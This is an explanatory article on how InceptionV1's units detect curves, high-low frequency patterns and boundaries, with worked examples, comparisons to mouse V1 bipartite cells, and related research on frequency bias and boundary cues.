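Suppose a filter's weighted sum for a striped grating is $10\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the grating's phase relative to the filter. A copy shifted by a quarter of a wavelength gives $10\sin\varphi$. Each of these filters has a partner with negated weights, all biases are zero, and the conv2d1 unit gives all four outputs a weight of 1.

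| Phase of the grating | Filter after ReLU | Negative partner after ReLU | Sum of this pair | Sum of the shifted pair | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 45° | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 135° | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 180° | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Swapping light and dark changes the phase by 180 degrees, which leaves the sum of a pair unchanged. But the sum of one pair still depends on position, and sliding the grating by a quarter of a wavelength reduces it from 10 to 0. The shifted pair responds when the first pair's sum is 0. The total of both pairs still varies between 10 and 14.1, whereas the squared outputs in the energy model add up to a constant. Adding more shifted copies would reduce this variation.

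Since conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, it cannot combine neighboring positions, so the shifted copies have to be separate conv2d0 filters. The max pooling before conv2d1 adds some further tolerance to shifts by passing on each filter's strongest response among positions up to four pixels apart.

Without the ReLU, a filter and its negative partner would cancel at every phase, and this complex Gabor unit would not work. The expanded weights from the pixels to the unit are all zero for the same reason, so anyone who read only those weights would wrongly conclude that the unit detects nothing.

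In the pattern Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases," the network detects several cases separately, and a later unit responds to any of them. They also found it in deeper layers, where some units detect dog heads facing left and others detect those facing right. The two groups inhibit each other over several layers before a later unit combines them. A network could have handled both directions more simply by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

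### Lines and small curves

Each conv2d2 unit applies a 3×3 grid of weights to every conv2d1 map, and neighboring positions in those maps lie four pixels apart in the image. A simplified vertical line detector weights a vertical complex Gabor unit by 1 in the middle column of the grid and by −0.5 in the columns on either side. If a single line produces a response of 10 at only the three middle positions, the sum is 30. A texture of vertical stripes produces 10 at all nine positions, and the sum is 30 − 30 = 0. According to *Curve Detectors*, line and curve detectors seem to use weak inhibition from parallel lines in this way to distinguish a single line from a repeating texture.

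Line detectors also respond to color contrast. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights from color-contrast units to line detectors. Color borders along a detector's preferred line excite the detector, whatever the hues, and borders that cross that line at right angles inhibit it, so a line with different colors on its two sides produces a stronger response.

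To detect a small curve, a unit needs edge segments whose angle changes from one position to the next. For a curve shaped like an opening parenthesis, the top segment leans right, the middle one is vertical and the bottom one leans left. A straight vertical line matches only the middle segment, but that still contributes a third of the full sum. If the bias is small enough, the unit responds weakly to the line. This explains why conv2d2 units respond moderately to incomplete versions of their patterns.

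Edges can also form patterns around a point. A unit excited by edges perpendicular to lines running out from its center detects a tiny circle. If the edges point outward instead, the unit detects diverging lines.

### Circles, triangles and the absence of color

The small-circle detectors in mixed3a combine small curves with the one tiny-circle unit in conv2d2. Curves shaped like an opening parenthesis excite a circle detector from the left of its center, and those shaped like a closing parenthesis excite it from the right. Curves in other orientations complete the ring. If curves on opposite sides are swapped, every curve faces away from the center, forming what Olah's team calls an evolute detector. At larger scales, curves in mixed3a form a medium-sized evolute detector in mixed3b, and curves in mixed3b form large circle and evolute detectors in the next layer, mixed4a.

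Triangle detectors in mixed3a receive excitation from line detectors in conv2d2, including some that respond to a line away from the center of their receptive field. The lines differ in orientation and position, with one line for each side of the triangle. If the weights are equal, two sides alone give two thirds of the excitation that all three would. That may be why later layers often seem to use these units just to detect several edges at once.

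Nearly all the large weights of mixed3a's black-and-white detector are negative and come from color units. Olah's team describes the calculation as NOT (color 1 OR color 2 OR ...). Suppose the bias is 5 and each color unit has a weight of −1. A gray patch activates no color unit, so the output is 5. A red patch that activates one of them at 8 gives −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. The unit only approximates this logic, because three weak colors at 2 each also reduce its output to zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit with only negative weights could never respond without a positive bias.

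The next layer uses such detectors to compare regions. Unit 208 in mixed3b responds to black and white in the center of its receptive field. Its five strongest inputs are mixed3a units that respond to black and white on one side and color on the other, which makes the direct weights hard to interpret. The expanded weights from conv2d2, which skip mixed3a, are simpler and show that color in the center inhibits the unit. Skipping a layer had the opposite effect for boundary unit 345, where it hid the unit's function.

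### What curve detectors respond to

Ten units in mixed3b form the curve family that Cammarata's team studied. Each unit responds most strongly to curves in a different orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, but it also responds to a wide range of other radii. Even a nearly straight edge excites a unit somewhat if its angle is right.

Tighter curves excite a unit over a wider range of orientations. An arc of length $L$ on a circle of radius $r$ turns through an angle of $L/r$ radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through about 14 degrees at a radius of 240 pixels, 57 degrees at 60 pixels and 115 degrees at 30 pixels. A tighter arc of the same length contains more directions, so it is more likely to contain some that the unit detects.

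The units might therefore detect any shape with an edge at the right angle, not curves in particular. To check, the team drew corners made of two straight lines and rotated them. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of some part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. The team then rounded the corners in steps, and each step raised the peak response, so curvature itself contributes to the response.

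Changes in brightness, texture and color had little effect on the units' responses, although the responses were somewhat stronger when the two sides of the curve had different colors. In 2018, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, had already found many units in an image classifier that were selective for the curvature of an object's outline wherever it appeared. Evidence for curve tuning therefore comes from more than one team, and Pospisil and colleagues used methods from electrophysiology rather than relying on feature visualization.

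The ten units cover orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones in their combined tuning curve. "Double curve" units, which respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps.

### How a curve detector is built

Curve detection develops over several layers. Some conv2d2 units respond to several small nested curves, which the team thinks helps later detectors tolerate different radii. Others respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. Fuller curve detectors appear in mixed3a. Together with line detectors, they supply most of the input to the ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

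The mixed3b units have 5×5 grids of expanded weights. If an earlier detector has the same orientation as the mixed3b unit, the positive weights in its grid trace the curve. At each point along the curve, a smaller curve that follows its direction excites the mixed3b unit. If the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are stronger toward the end of the curve where the smaller detector fits better. Curves of the opposite orientation inhibit the unit along the whole curve.

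This inhibition can explain why curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, while those in mixed3b do not. The team calls these weak responses "echoes". Suppose an early detector outputs 10 for its preferred curve and 3 for the opposite one, and a later unit subtracts the opposite detector's output from this detector's output. The later unit gets 10 − 3 = 7 for the preferred curve and 3 − 10 = −7 for the opposite curve. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which removes the echo.

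The weights can also be used to examine a curve detector's response to an individual photograph. Multiplying each mixed3a unit's activity by its weight gives that unit's contribution to the response. Cammarata's team made images of these contributions to find the faint curves in photographs that had seemed to contain none. The method is approximate because it treats the response before the ReLU as a weighted sum of mixed3a outputs, while the curve units are in the 5×5 branch, where the bottleneck has its own ReLU.

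Short lines at right angles to the curve slightly increase the curve unit's response. The team calls this effect "combing", and its cause remains unexplained. Such lines might help the unit detect curves in objects like spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim. But combing could also be a side effect of how the network avoids responding to repeating textures. If detectors of perpendicular lines excite a curve unit, and parallel lines suppress those detectors, then a texture of parallel lines removes some of the curve unit's excitation. This limits the inhibition, because the curve unit can't lose more excitation than the perpendicular-line detectors contributed. Real perpendicular lines would then also excite the curve unit, producing combing.

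### Replacing the circuit by hand

The hand-set curve detectors test this account of the weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the circuit, which has about 50,000 weights. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed detectors for longer lines and early curves, and these feed the final curve detectors. At each step, a unit has positive weights along the shape it should detect.

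The team tested the artificial units on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and they responded approximately as the trained units did. InceptionV1 also reportedly regained most of its original performance when the hand-set units replaced its own curve units. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much performance the network loses when the curve units are deleted, since they make up only ten of mixed3b's 480 units.

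The hand-set artificial units handle variation in color and texture less well than the trained ones, so clean drawings suit them. The comparison shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves with roughly the right tuning, but not that it accounts for everything the trained units do on photographs, where the smaller weights and the inputs from color units may matter more.

### Rotated copies of one circuit

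Writing so many weights by hand was practical because most of them repeat. Researchers call a function $f$ equivariant if

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

where $g$ is a transformation such as a rotation. For ten evenly spaced curve detectors, turning the image by 36 degrees moves the activity from each unit to the next. Olah and colleagues found a similar symmetry in the weights:

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

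If $T$ replaces each unit with the version rotated by some angle, the grid of weights connecting the new units is the original grid rotated by the same angle. Ten early and ten late curve detectors have 100 grids of weights between them. If the symmetry were perfect, only the difference in orientation would matter, so ten grids would determine the rest.

The same idea applies to circuits in which only one side has rotated copies. High-low frequency detectors, for instance, are all built from the same two inputs, one for fine texture and one for coarse, arranged at different rotations. In the reverse case, rotated copies combine into a unit with no preferred direction. For example, green-purple contrast units, each placed on the side of the center that suits its orientation, form a detector for a green spot surrounded by purple.

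Weights can vary with hue instead of rotation. Color center-surround units excite those of the same hue in the next layer and inhibit those of slightly different hues, while the weights between units of very different hues are close to zero.

To test whether these symmetries reflect something about the task, Olah's team trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its mixed3b layer learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and oriented-fur detectors. The result supports the catalog because the design required rotated copies but didn't determine which patterns the units would detect. The evidence is informal, since the team matched the families by their visualizations. The network's accuracy was also "abysmal", which the team attributed to a lack of tuning.

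Natural equivariance is only approximate. Some families lack a copy at a certain orientation, and one unit may have a connection that the others don't. Someone who studies one curve detector and assumes that the other nine work the same way could miss these exceptions.

### Are the published circuits typical?

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the curve detectors in their diagram of rotated weights for clean weights and even spacing. They also chose hue units with simple connections, and note that units for a range of hues, such as yellow to red, have more complicated connections. A skeptic could reasonably suspect that the published circuits are the few that make sense.

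The online release of connections for every unit in the catalog partly answers this. Anyone can pick a unit that the team did not write about and see whether its inputs fit its label. But the 50 strongest connections are only about a fifth of the 256 inputs available to a mixed3b unit, and publishing the connections does not itself verify the labels. A stronger test would be to choose units at random, have one person describe each unit's algorithm from the weights, and have another use the description to predict the unit's responses to new images.

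Automatic methods can at least remove the researcher's choice of connections. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) scores the parts of a network by their importance to a chosen feature and deletes the less important ones, leaving a circuit that computes nearly the same response. Applying this method to many features in networks trained on ImageNet shows how much the necessary circuit size varies.

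A small circuit that reproduces a response can still misrepresent how the full network computes it. The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with most weights fixed at zero, which *Visualizing Weights* had suggested might make circuits easier to read. They then pruned the models to isolate the parts responsible for particular tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that such pruned circuits can succeed even at a nonsensical task, use some units for different purposes than the full model does, and behave differently on inputs slightly unlike those used for pruning. The hand-set curve circuit faces a similar risk, which testing on varied photographs would reduce.

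Weights are also hard to interpret when units respond to several unrelated things. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies such units as one of two main obstacles to reading a network's weights directly. Curve detectors mostly avoid this problem because they respond to little besides curves. This makes them useful for demonstrating how to read weights, but they are poor evidence about the many mixed3b units that have no short description.

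## High-low frequency detectors, from 2020

While sorting the units of mixed3a, Olah's team found fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of the receptive field and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. Nobody had predicted such units, whereas curve detectors were unsurprising because neuroscientists had already found curve-selective cells in animals. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, published in January 2021, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues tested what the units detect and traced how the network builds them. The unexpected family is a useful check on the catalog because researchers are less likely to imagine a pattern they weren't looking for.

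### What the fifteen units respond to

Feature visualizations of the units all show a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For unit 136, the team also generated a set of images using an objective term that rewarded differences among them. The details varied, but the contrast between fine and coarse remained.

Photographs that activate unit 136 often show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The unit also responds to the text of a watermark and to the place where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. In both cases the frequency changes without an object's edge, so the unit responds to more than object boundaries.

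For the tuning curves, the team drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. Line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees because a line looks the same after half a turn, but here half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides. The drawings do not rule out every other explanation. For example, they do not show how a unit responds to two textures with the same frequency but different contrast.

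### How the weights produce the response

A single filter on pixels could not detect this pattern, because reversing light and dark in a texture flips the sign of the filter's weighted sum but leaves the texture just as fine. The network must produce a positive signal wherever fine texture occurs before it can compare two places.

Most of unit 110's strong inputs from conv2d2 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. All the high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups of inputs, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones.

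Schubert's team checked this grouping with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. For a detector $u$, the approximation is

$$W_u(c,p) \approx a_{\mathrm{HF}}(c)\,s_{\mathrm{HF},u}(p) + a_{\mathrm{LF}}(c)\,s_{\mathrm{LF},u}(p)$$

Here $W_u(c,p)$ is the weight from input unit $c$ at position $p$. The amounts $a_{\mathrm{HF}}(c)$ and $a_{\mathrm{LF}}(c)$ give unit $c$'s share in the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. These amounts are the same for every detector and cannot be negative. The spatial patterns $s$ differ between detectors and can have either sign.

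As a small example, take a detector with three inputs and only two positions.

| Input unit | Weight on the left | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture A | 2 | −2 |
| Fine texture B | 1 | −1 |
| Coarse pattern | −3 | 3 |

The high-frequency factor has amounts of 2, 1 and 0 for the three inputs, and its spatial pattern is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. The low-frequency factor has amounts of 0, 0 and 3, and its pattern is −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Multiplying each factor's amounts by its pattern and adding the results gives the table. Suppose that each input outputs 4 where its preferred texture is present and 0 elsewhere, and that the bias is zero.

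| Image | Sum from the fine-texture inputs | Sum from the coarse-pattern input | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −12 | −12 | 0 |
| Fine on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine left, blank right | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The example also shows a weakness in the method. If negative amounts were allowed, one factor with the amounts 2, 1 and −3 would reproduce the weights exactly. Because they are not allowed, the method always separates two groups of inputs that have opposite spatial patterns, as the groups in the real detectors nearly do. The split is therefore less informative than the finding that inputs within each group prefer similar frequencies.

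To test that preference, the team filled images with a single texture and varied its orientation and wavelength, from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The high-frequency factor responded to short wavelengths and the low-frequency factor to long ones, and orientation made little difference to either. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colors fill the high-frequency side of the visualizations.

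InceptionV1's design could make the two factors look cleaner than they are, because these detectors come after a bottleneck and their expanded weights are already a kind of factorization. But the team found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

Unit 181 in conv2d2 fits this scheme less neatly because it already responds to a contrast between textures. Unit 70 in mixed3a seems to use it as another detector of fine texture. If unit 70 used it to detect the contrast, the positive weights between them should form a stripe down the middle, where the textures meet. In the next layer, high-low frequency detectors contribute mainly to boundary detectors.

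### The same units in other networks

Schubert's team looked for high-low frequency detectors in three other architectures and found individual units that matched, so they did not have to combine several units to imitate one.

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

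In each network, the detectors together cover all orientations. The team also factorized the weights of such detectors in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and in each network found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor with nearly opposite spatial patterns. This matters more than the resemblance between visualizations because it means the networks also compute the response in a similar way.

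Depth here is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The detectors appear at strikingly similar depths across the networks, but the layer number itself varies. They appear in AlexNet's second convolutional layer, while a depth of 29% in a 50-layer network is about layer 14.

The detectors may be common because photographers usually focus on their subject and leave the background blurred. The team also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, so the detectors do not depend on ImageNet's object categories. But scene photographs contain blur too. Training a network on images that are sharp throughout would show whether blur is necessary, or whether ordinary differences between textures are enough.

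### Finding two-part neurons in the mouse

In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues described cells in mouse V1 that resemble these units in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*. They asked how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding strongly. Earlier researchers had mostly tested this with simple stimuli such as gratings.

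The team first built a "digital twin", a network that predicts how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. They showed awake mice 5,100 grayscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 with calcium imaging, which measures a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active. They then trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the responses, using the same convolutional layers for all neurons and separate output weights for each. The model also corrected for eye movements, running and pupil size. On 100 photographs left out of training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after adjustment for noise, across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

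For each chosen neuron, the team used the twin to generate the image with the highest predicted response, called the most exciting input. Starting from noisy copies of that image, they then generated 20 "varied exciting inputs" by minimizing

$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\mathrm{MEI}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

$r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\mathrm{MEI}}$ is the predicted response to the most exciting input, and $d$ is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalizes any image predicted to produce less than 85% of the highest response. The second term pushes the two most similar images apart, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Using the average distance instead would have let the images form a few clusters of near-copies.

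The method gave the right answers for simulated cells. All 20 images for a simple cell were the same Gabor pattern, while those for a complex cell had the same orientation and frequency but different phases. Some mouse neurons behaved like simple or complex cells. Others, which the team called texture cells, responded to almost any patch of a particular texture.

Many neurons did not fit any of these descriptions. Part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the rest accepted different pieces of one texture. Ding's team called these neurons bipartite cells and modelled their images as

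$$I = m_V T + m_F I_{\mathrm{MEI}}$$

The mask $m_V$ selects the variable part, which the model fills with a random piece of the texture $T$. The mask $m_F$ selects the fixed part, which the model copies from the most exciting input.

### What the live neurons did

A digital twin can be wrong about images unlike those used to train it, so the team tested the generated images on the same neurons the next day. Each set contained 20 images, shown once each.

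| Images shown to the live neurons | Average response |
|---|---|
| Varied exciting inputs | 75% of the response to the most exciting input |
| Fixed part plus pieces of texture | 86% of the response to the varied exciting inputs |
| Texture over the whole receptive field | 31% of the response to the varied exciting inputs |
| Random changes to the most exciting input | 55% of the response to the varied exciting inputs |
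| Photograph patches similar to the most exciting input | 63% of the response to the varied exciting inputs |

The 75% is somewhat below the twin's predicted 85%, but still high for a V1 neuron. When the team ran 41 million photograph patches through the twin, only 0.17% produced more than 64% of the highest response. The varied exciting inputs all differed more in pixel values from the most exciting input than the random changes and photograph patches did, so the neurons' tolerance depends on the kind of change and not only on its size.

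Further tests showed that both parts of the receptive field matter. Blanking out the fixed part of the most exciting input reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable part reduced it to 33%. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture in the variable part reduced it to 74%.

To test whether mice can see the differences among the varied exciting inputs, the team tried to identify, from the activity of all the recorded V1 neurons, which of two such images a mouse was viewing. They succeeded in 80% of trials for the median pair, so the information does reach V1. The team also repeated the modelling with electrode recordings from 364 neurons in six other mice and got similar results, which makes an artifact of calcium imaging unlikely.

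The experiments do not establish how common bipartite cells are. In nine of the 14 mice, the team chose neurons for the live tests from those with relatively high tolerance, but confirmed the main results with randomly chosen neurons in the other five. Their index of two-part structure also varies continuously, with medians of 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. Like the ratio used to separate simple from complex cells, the index does not by itself identify a separate kind of neuron.

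### What only the digital twin predicts

The link with high-low frequency detectors depends on which frequencies the two parts prefer. In the images generated with the twin, the variable part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part for 76.5% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. The team then used only the twin to analyze the neurons' preferences among more than a million crops from photographs of birds, in which people had marked the bird's outline. For 51.4% of the neurons, the outline lined up better with the division between the two parts in the crops that excited the neuron most than in random crops. For 4.9%, it lined up better in the random crops.

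Because outlines in photographs differ in many ways at once, Ding and colleagues replaced the bird and the background with striped gratings and found each neuron's preferred crop.

| Preferred crop | Share of mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary between different frequencies | 39.2% |
| Boundary between different orientations | 21.6% |
| Boundary between different frequencies and orientations | 38.3% |
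| One grating throughout | 0.9% |

By contrast, 83.3% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells preferred a single grating. The variable part lined up with the finer grating whether that grating was on the bird or the background, so the neurons seem to respond to the difference in frequency rather than to the object.

These percentages count only each neuron's top-ranked image, which may have scored only slightly higher than the next one. Frequency had only a weak effect when the team put pieces of photographs into one part at a time. The median correlation between a piece's frequency and the predicted response was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part.

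Andreas Tolias, one of the study's leaders, said in a statement from the University of Göttingen that the neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, the signals needed to separate an object from its background. The recordings support the two-part structure more directly than they support this interpretation. They confirm that the generated images excite live neurons, and most of those images have finer patterns in the variable part. But the team did not show the mice the grating boundaries or the marked bird photographs. Showing a mouse two gratings side by side, then swapping them, would test the interpretation directly.

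### How close is the parallel?

*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both brains and artificial networks. The published abstract omits this suggestion, but the discussion keeps the comparison with high-low frequency detectors. That comparison is based on similar descriptions, because the team did not run their method on InceptionV1's units.

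The descriptions match only on the high-frequency side. InceptionV1's low-frequency factor responds to coarse patterns in general, whereas the low-frequency part of a bipartite cell responds only to a particular pattern in a particular place. When Ding's team let both parts vary, the generated images excited the neurons less. The frequencies are also high only relative to mouse vision. In the grating test, "high frequency" meant stripes about 6 to 16 degrees of visual angle apart.

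It is also not known whether the mouse builds these cells the way InceptionV1 does. The team looked for clues in MICrONS, which combines recordings from one mouse's visual cortex with a reconstruction of the connections between its neurons. They studied 19 neurons that formed 706 connected pairs with others. On average, the receiving neuron tolerated more variation than the sending one, as in Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. The average increase in the tolerance index was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs whose branches passed close together without connecting, so the extra effect is small. The team did not trace separate inputs for fine and coarse patterns, which would be needed to show that the wiring matches that of the detectors.

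Generating varied images that excite each of the fifteen mixed3a units would make the comparison with the mouse cells much stronger. If the coarse side of those images also kept a fixed pattern while the fine side changed, the units and the mouse cells would share more than a preference for two frequencies.

### Why a classifier's sensitivity to frequency is a different question

Researchers also study how much a whole classifier depends on high and low frequencies. They usually split an image into waves with a Fourier transform, then remove or disturb the waves in some range of frequencies. This measures how much those frequencies matter to the classifier, wherever they occur in the image. A high-low frequency detector instead compares the frequencies in two places.

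Rotating an image by 180 degrees doesn't change how much energy it has at each frequency, but it can change the detector's output. If the original has fine texture on the left and a coarse pattern on the right, the detector in the worked example outputs 24 for the original and 0 for the rotated version. A classifier without any such detectors could still depend heavily on fine texture.

Experiments on whole classifiers can also seem to disagree because they test different things. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed eight selected CIFAR-10 images for which a ResNet-18's answer followed the high frequencies, which people can barely see. The network classified these images correctly from the high frequencies alone but not from the low ones. When the team trained networks on only part of the spectrum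 and tested them on ordinary images, low frequencies were far more useful. At one cutoff, a network trained on the low frequencies reached 75.2% accuracy, while one trained on the high frequencies reached 10.0%, which is chance level for ten categories.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) nevertheless obtained about 50% accuracy on ImageNet from high frequencies that were nearly invisible to people. Their networks were trained and tested on filtered images, whereas Wang's were trained on filtered images and tested on ordinary ones. The images and cutoffs also differed. High frequencies can therefore contain plenty of information about an image's category, even if a network trained on them alone fails on ordinary photographs.

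Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to test images, each of the same total strength. Networks with ordinary training misclassified many images at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random noise, or with small changes designed to cause mistakes, made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

Frequency explained only part of these networks' errors. Noise and fog can have the same power spectrum and still look very different. Training a network on images with random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency made it more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest simulated fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

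The boundary between "high" and "low" also affects the results. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy and removed one band at a time. The higher bands mattered more for small images (CIFAR-10 and house numbers), while lower bands tended to matter more for larger images of animals and faces. Switching between VGG, ResNet and DenseNet changed the size of the effect but hardly changed which bands mattered. Across all the datasets, removing middle or high bands reduced accuracy the most relative to the change in pixel values, and they concluded that "mid-frequency" describes the bias better than "high-frequency".

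More accurate classifiers may depend less on fine patterns. In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) computed heatmaps of the pixels that most affected the decisions of over 150 models and measured the frequencies in them. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had smoother heatmaps. This evidence is indirect, because a heatmap can mark a large, smooth region as important when the model is using the fine texture inside it. The team also treated each image as a sum of waves and swapped the waves' phases between images, which changes how the waves line up but keeps their strengths. More accurate models relied more on the phases, though even the best reached only about half of human performance.

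"Frequency" can also refer to a network's output instead of the image, as it does in Chen and colleagues' work on layer convergence. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) gradually blended one photograph into another and recorded how quickly networks' predictions changed. The predictions of more accurate CIFAR-10 networks changed more smoothly between images of the same category and more abruptly between images of different categories.

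## Boundary and texture units and the use of several cues to find edges

The boundary detectors in mixed3b combine the output of high-low frequency detectors with edges and color contrast, because no single cue reliably marks where an object ends.

### Edges without boundaries, and boundaries without edges

*Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines an edge as an abrupt change in a simple property of the image, such as brightness or color. It defines a boundary as a contour where the pixels change from belonging to one object or surface to belonging to another.

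A striped shirt has many sharp brightness edges that are not boundaries. The edge of a shadow on a pavement is not a boundary either, because the pavement continues on both sides of it. Conversely, two textured surfaces can meet with hardly any change in average brightness. In one photograph that Martin's team used, the top of a man's shoulder had no visible edge, yet the people who outlined it agreed surprisingly well about where it was, presumably because they knew what a shoulder looks like.

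The Canny detector, a standard program for finding edges, looks for steep changes in brightness, so it wrongly responds all over textured regions and misses boundaries between textures of similar brightness.

### Comparing the two halves of a disc

Martin's team instead placed a small disc at each point of the image, cut it in half, and compared the two halves. For brightness, they compared histograms:

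$$\chi^2(g,h) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(g_i-h_i)^2}{g_i+h_i}$$

Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the shares of each half's pixels that fall in brightness range $i$. Suppose the ranges are dark, gray and bright. If the whole disc lies on a shirt with narrow black and white stripes, both halves are half dark and half bright, so the difference is 0 despite the edges between stripes. If one half lies on the shirt and the other on a gray wall, the histograms are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), and the difference is 1, the maximum, even though the average brightness is the same.

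The color comparison works the same way. For texture, the program first applies 13 small filters, most of them oriented, and assigns each pixel to one of a limited number of typical response patterns, called textons. It then compares how often each texton occurs in the two halves.

To learn how much each cue should count, the team used 200 photographs that people had divided into "things" or "parts of things", and kept 100 more for testing. The fitted probability of a boundary was

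$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(3.08-0.31B-0.53C-0.44T)}$$

where $B$, $C$ and $T$ are the differences in brightness, color and texture, scaled to equal variance. If all three are 3, the probability is 68%. If only the color difference is 3 and the others are 0, it is 18%, and for brightness alone it is 10%.

Without color, the weights were 0.50 for brightness and 0.52 for texture. Adding color reduced the brightness weight more than the texture weight, probably because changes in color and brightness often coincide. Each cue still contributed information that the others lacked. Around an ear, for example, brightness located the outline precisely but produced false responses inside the ear, while texture gave a strong response a few pixels away from the outline. Brightness and texture together clearly outperformed the older detectors, mainly because the older detectors could not handle texture.

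Six more flexible classifiers did about as well as the plain weighted sum, although Martin and colleagues had expected more complicated rules to help, such as ignoring brightness edges inside textured areas. A single layer of a neural network could therefore plausibly combine the cues, since each of its units also computes a weighted sum.

### Which cues help most

*A systematic comparison between visual cues for boundary detection* (Mély, Kim and colleagues, 2016) added motion and depth. The team filmed 100 short scenes with a stereo camera, had students outline the objects, and simulated early visual cells for each cue. One set of classifiers used the cells' outputs directly, and another compared the two halves of a disc. The F-scores combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of boundaries found.

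| Cue | Cell outputs used directly | Halves compared |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance (filter responses) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intensity (raw pixel values) | Not applicable | 0.66 |
| Double-opponent color | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Single-opponent color | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Motion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Depth | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Comparing regions worked better for every cue. All the cues together scored 0.72, close to the students' 0.76 agreement with one another. Mély and colleagues rank motion and depth well below the other cues, but in these scores motion ties with single-opponent color and only depth is clearly behind. Neither motion nor depth added much to the combination. The team suspects this is because its simulated cells model processing only up to V1, and does not conclude that motion and depth are poor cues.

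A cue's score on its own was a poor guide to its value in combination. Double-opponent color did well alone, but most of its classifiers received strong negative weights when all the cues were combined. They responded strongly inside textured regions as well as at boundaries, so subtracting their output reduced false alarms from texture.

### Boundary unit 345

InceptionV1 had no outlines to learn from, but some units in its mixed3b layer combine cues in a similar way. One of them, unit 345, responds to vertical boundaries. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, it receives excitation from edge detectors, color-contrast units, line-end detectors, and high-low frequency detectors. Line ends are probably useful because an object in front of a patterned background interrupts the pattern's lines at its outline.

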